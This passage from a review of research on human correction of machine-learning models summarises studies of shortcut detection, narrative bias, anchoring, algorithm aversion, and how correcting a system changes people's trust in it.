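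In Alavi's newer method, software writes captions for images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and for images that it gets right with high confidence. The method derives suspected shortcuts from the differences between the two sets of captions, then edits the images to test whether each one affects the model's score. Without being given a list of candidate shortcuts, it identified the background and the watermark in the bird photographs, and gender in a set of faces that the model sorted by hair colour.

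At first the method also wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits as shortcuts, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. These false alarms disappeared when Alavi compared each suspected shortcut with a placebo edit instead of with minor changes to the image. Fixing the fault was harder than finding it. When software generated the edited training images, accuracy in the worst group of bird photographs reached only 79%, compared with 98% with exact edits.

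### Examples that flatter the model

People can also misjudge a repair because of the examples they see. Many correction methods select examples that the model is unsure about, which leaves out the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the resulting false impression *narrative bias*. They measured it as

narrative bias = score on the examples shown − score on separate test data

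where the score is F1. In one simulation, 100 red points lay in 25 small clusters among 941 blue points. The software kept asking about red clusters that the model had already found and ignored the others. With one way of choosing examples, the model's average F1 was 0.55 on the test data but about 0.85 on the examples it showed, a bias of 0.30.

The bias was usually negative on 15 ordinary data sets, because uncertain examples are hard and make a model look worse than it is. It became positive when the researchers added clusters of serious errors to the same data. Examples chosen by the model therefore overstate its performance most when it has serious faults that it doesn't detect.

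Their remedy is to summarise the whole model as 5 to 30 short rules and have the person look for a case that a rule gets wrong. In the simulation with red clusters, this raised the model's average F1 to 0.70. All the users were simulated, though, and a real person might not spot a bad rule so easily. A summary can also be too coarse to show a subtle fault. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest this as a reason why the FIND system dealt better with obvious faults than with subtle ones.

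This remedy is good for finding errors but not for calibrating trust. Someone who looks only for mistakes will see mostly mistakes, and may trust the model too little. A random sample is a better basis for judging overall accuracy, although it may contain few rare cases.

### Mistakes in people's corrections

A repair can also fail because a small share of the corrections are wrong. In one of Alavi's tests, some of the edited bird photographs showed a bird of the other class but kept the original label. When 5% of the edits had this fault and the training corrected only for the background, accuracy in the worst group fell from 93% to 63%. Training that also corrected for the watermark tolerated more errors. Alavi added the errors deliberately, but a person who approves altered images could make the same mistake.

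People might also anchor on the model's output, keeping their corrections too close to the first answer they see. Early impressions of the AI can matter too. In a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw the AI's correct decisions first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw its errors first underestimated it. But participants in this study couldn't correct the AI.

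*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of order in a correction task. Participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box showing where an image classifier had supposedly found it. They had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier was fictional, and the researchers had placed every box.

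In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were right. For one group, the share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another, it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%. The order made little difference. On average, the boxes people left on the screen covered 75–76% of the face in all three groups. Trust ratings were also nearly identical, at 3.06 to 3.13 out of 7.

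The order in which people saw the model's errors had the clearest effect when the face was hard to find and the model's box was wrong. In those cases, people's final boxes overlapped the model's by 19% if they had seen most of the errors early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Seeing errors early seems to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model.

The results also suggest a small anchoring effect. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face, so someone who placed every box perfectly would have overlapped the model's wrong boxes by 12.5% on average. The actual overlap was 14% for easy photographs and 22% for hard ones. People mostly ignored a wrong box when they could see the face, but stayed closer to it when they were unsure.

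People's boxes covered 80% of the face when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. Anyone who confirmed a right box automatically scored 100%, so the difference doesn't measure how much wrong boxes misled people.

In the second experiment, 354 people checked two sets of 40 photographs. The model's accuracy in the first set was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while the model supposedly learned from everyone's corrections. All groups checked the same second set, in which 60% of the boxes were right. People's agreement with the model no longer differed significantly between groups, and neither did their trust ratings. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed.

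These results are reassuring for simple corrections, but finding a face takes no special knowledge. A clerk deciding whether a late invoice is evidence of fraud may trust her own judgement less and stay closer to the model's. The experiments also used a fictional classifier that never learned from the corrections, so they can't show whether boxes that cover 69% of a face are accurate enough to repair a real classifier.

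## How giving corrections changes trust

Correcting a system can change how much a person trusts it, whether or not the correction works. Some researchers expect people to be more willing to use an imperfect system if they have some control over it. Others expect people who fix errors to remember them, and so to think the system is worse than it is.

### Control makes people more willing to use a model

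People often refuse to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether giving people control over the forecasts would change this. In the first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model could make the forecasts for them, and they all knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

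When people had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged ones, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. In a second experiment with 816 people, the amount of control hardly mattered as long as people had some. The model was chosen by 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts, 71% of those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% of those who could change them by up to 2.

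In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts and learned their average error after the first. Those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied and rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had to use it that way in the first round. However, the second group hadn't made any forecasts of their own, so they hadn't learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

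Using the model more was a good decision because its forecasts were more accurate than the participants' own. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely, 18.2 for those who used them unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. But Dietvorst and colleagues never varied the model's accuracy. If being able to adjust forecasts also makes people more willing to use a model that is less accurate than they are, it will lower their accuracy.

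Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. As before, being able to adjust the forecasts made people more willing to use the model. Graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day had no significant effect.

### Correcting obvious errors

People value a tool less when they see it make more mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people bid an average of $0.27 to use a diagram-drawing tool after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Lower bids make sense for a less accurate tool. But if two people see the same errors, it is harder to justify one trusting the system less because she had to fix them.

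Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found this pattern in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). They had 153 people review 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around faces. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and made 18 of the 90 results wrong. Every participant marked each result right or wrong. One group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the system learned from these corrections between rounds.

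The people who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. Both effects were small, accounting for about 4% and 5% of the variation in people's answers. The researchers suggest that people remember errors better when they fix them, because fixing an error takes more time and effort than noticing it. The researchers assigned who made corrections, so earlier doubts about the system can't easily explain the difference. Such doubts might explain the lower trust among the clinicians studied by Furby and colleagues.

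Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. People noticed the trend, but it had no significant effect on their trust at the end. Equal trust is reasonable as a judgement of the whole session, because everyone saw 18 errors, but not as a guide to the next photograph, because by the last round one version of the system was right 90% of the time and another 70%.

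Participants who corrected boxes also differed from the others in believing that the system was learning. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) separated the effect of giving corrections from the effect of that belief. In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed the same kind of photographs, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. Some people redrew boxes, and others only marked results as right or wrong. Within each group, the researchers falsely told participants in half the conditions that the system was learning from them.

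| Measure | Redrawing boxes, compared with marking right or wrong | Being told that the system was learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived change in the system | More negative (p < 0.05) | No significant effect |
| Estimated accuracy | Borderline (p = 0.050), reported as not significant | No significant effect |
| Trust | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The paper's abstract states that correcting objective errors lowered trust. The 2020 experiment supports this, but the new experiment's trust scale does not. The new experiment also reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. The effect of telling people that the system was learning is also uncertain, because they may not have been convinced. They rated their agreement that the system used their feedback correctly at only 4.7 out of 7.

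Memorable errors may also explain why Dietvorst and colleagues got such different results. Their participants adjusted forecasts without seeing the right answers and learned only their average error afterwards, so they had no individual mistakes to remember. They were also adjusting forecasts to earn more money, whereas the people who redrew boxes had to fix every error and gained nothing from it.

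### Correcting the reasons for an answer

In the other two experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, a simple text classifier decided whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. It listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. The researchers had made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as evidence of history rather than computer science.

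One group only reviewed the results. A second corrected wrong answers and rated how relevant the five words were, and a third also edited the list of words. The classifier never changed and was right on 80% of the passages in each of three rounds, but the second and third groups believed it was learning from them.

The first of these experiments had 144 participants, recruited online. The second had 94, from a university computing department, and varied the order of the passages. Neither showed a significant difference between the groups in estimated accuracy (p = 0.389 and 0.422) or trust (p = 0.431 and 0.226). But participants in both thought the classifier had become more accurate, including those who had only reviewed its results and had no reason to think it was learning.

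Honeycutt and colleagues think the results for photographs and passages differed because correcting the passages was more subjective. A face is either in the box or not, so redrawing the box fixes a mistake. People can disagree about which five words matter most, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do. This is plausible, but the researchers never compared subjective and objective corrections within one task. The tasks also differed in that only the text classifier showed reasons for its answers.

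In all three experiments, people's opinion of the system changed while its accuracy stayed the same. On average, they thought the face detector had got worse and the text classifier had got better. The system's performance didn't cause either change, so neither was calibration. Some people's estimates may have moved closer to 80% by chance.

### Explanations without a way to respond

Explanations can reveal faults that people then want to fix. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, examined what happens when they can't. In each of two experiments, 180 participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into hockey and baseball. The model was about 76% accurate in one experiment and 94% in the other. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. Some participants could not give feedback, others could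 confirm or correct the label, and the rest could name three words that the model should use.

The share who said they would be frustrated if they had to use the model was:

| Feedback people could give | Weaker model, no explanations | Weaker model, explanations | Stronger model, no explanations | Stronger model, explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| Labels | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
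| Important words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback did the opposite. Explanations with no way to respond were the worst combination, but only because the two effects added up, with no sign that being unable to respond made explanations especially frustrating. People's comments suggest that they were mostly frustrated by the model's poor quality, which the explanations revealed, in which case it was reasonable to trust it less.

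With the stronger model, none of the differences in frustration was significant. But people who had to name important words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who neither named words nor saw explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend combining explanations with a way for people to give detailed feedback.

The results for the weaker model also give some support to both original expectations. People who named important words trusted the model more than people who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower. Having control may make people more willing to use a system even as fixing its errors lowers their opinion of it.

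Many participants expected the model to improve by itself. Of the 60 people who gave the weaker model no feedback, 53% thought it would now get an email right that it had previously got wrong, as did 82% of those who gave feedback. The researchers applied people's feedback only after the sessions. It raised the weaker model's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 1. Yet participants' expectations of improvement were almost the same for both models, averaging 5.2 and 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

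### Changing the system or changing the person's view of it

If someone trusts a system too much, one remedy is to make the system better and another is to lower their trust. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to tell these apart during a conversation. It keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the system is and one for how much the user trusts it:

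gap = user's trust − system's trustworthiness

A gap counts as over-trust if it exceeds a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task. The user's score comes from their ratings and from whether they accept each answer.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A researcher, not the participants, made the corrections by secretly adding instructions to the participants' prompts. These instructions either introduced a flaw, corrected one or asked for more explanation. The researcher also judged how much each of these events should affect the system's score.

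| What the researcher added during over-trust | Times | System's score rose | User's trust rose | Gap narrowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Further explanation | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Statement of the system's limits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Corrections closed the gap by raising the system's score. Further explanation did not change the answer's accuracy but usually raised the user's trust, which makes over-trust worse. Standard warnings to check the output did very little. When the user trusted the chatbot too much and it showed only a warning, the user's trust score stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps.

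The distinction is useful, but these counts are weak evidence for it. The scoring rules treated every correction as evidence of trustworthiness, so the system's score was bound to rise. In one legal session, a correction raised the score from 0.49 to 0.73, which nearly closed the gap. The user then found an inconsistency in the corrected answer, and their trust fell. Across the study's nine corrections, users' trust rose five times and fell three times. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust by revealing a flaw the user hadn't noticed.

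In an interface that accepts corrections, a thank-you message or a better-looking explanation changes only the person's view of the system. Trust should rise after a correction only if the system has improved, and only for the cases where it has.

### What to show after a correction

An interface could help by showing the results of the checks described in the previous section. After the clerk's correction of the photographers' name tags, for example, the screen could show these invented results:

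| Information | Example | Has anyone tested it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured accuracy before and after | With the tags swapped, 60% before and 89% after. On ordinary photographs, 95% before and 91% after. | Not in any of these experiments |
| Where the change applies | All new photographs of hail and collision damage. The answer has changed on 14 open claims. | Only as part of a larger interface |
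| What stayed the same | Settled claims, and the model's estimates of repair costs. | Not in any of these experiments |

Showing the clerk the model's measured accuracy should help with the problem of memorable errors, because it includes the many cases that the clerk never had to fix. The closest test is the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people learned their average error between rounds. But everyone received this information, so its effect is unknown, and the model hadn't changed. In the 2020 face-detection experiment, people whose corrections seemed to raise accuracy were more convinced that the system was using their feedback than people who saw constant accuracy. They had to judge the accuracy from the photographs, and the apparent improvement didn't significantly raise their trust.

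The figures also have to come from the right cases. Ding and colleagues set the system's initial score at 0.925, its result on a general test of language models, so all 15 users counted as trusting it too little before they had asked anything. Small samples are a problem too, because if the engineers check only 20 photographs, an improvement from 80% to 90% is a difference of two photographs.

EluciDebug marked the messages that a correction had affected, but Kulesza and colleagues tested the program only as a whole, so they can't tell what the markings contributed. In the study by Smith-Renner and colleagues, participants often expected a model to improve without any feedback. Telling them what had stayed the same might have corrected this mistake.

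An interface could also show the model's new explanation, which people find very persuasive. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three versions of a session in which a model learned to classify tiny black-and-white images. The model made the same predictions in each version, three wrong and then two right. Without explanations, 65% of the students believed the model had learned to classify the images correctly. This rose to 77% when the explanations eventually highlighted the right pixels, and fell to 29% when they didn't. If the explanations were faithful, the students were right to treat them as evidence. But an explanation can improve more than the model does, so an interface should show it alongside the measured accuracy.

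A direct test would need a system that learns from some people's corrections and ignores other people's. Half of each group would see the system's measured accuracy before and after their corrections. If the display works, trust should rise among people whose corrections improved the system and stay the same among people whose corrections had no effect. Honeycutt and colleagues couldn't test this because neither of their systems learned from corrections.
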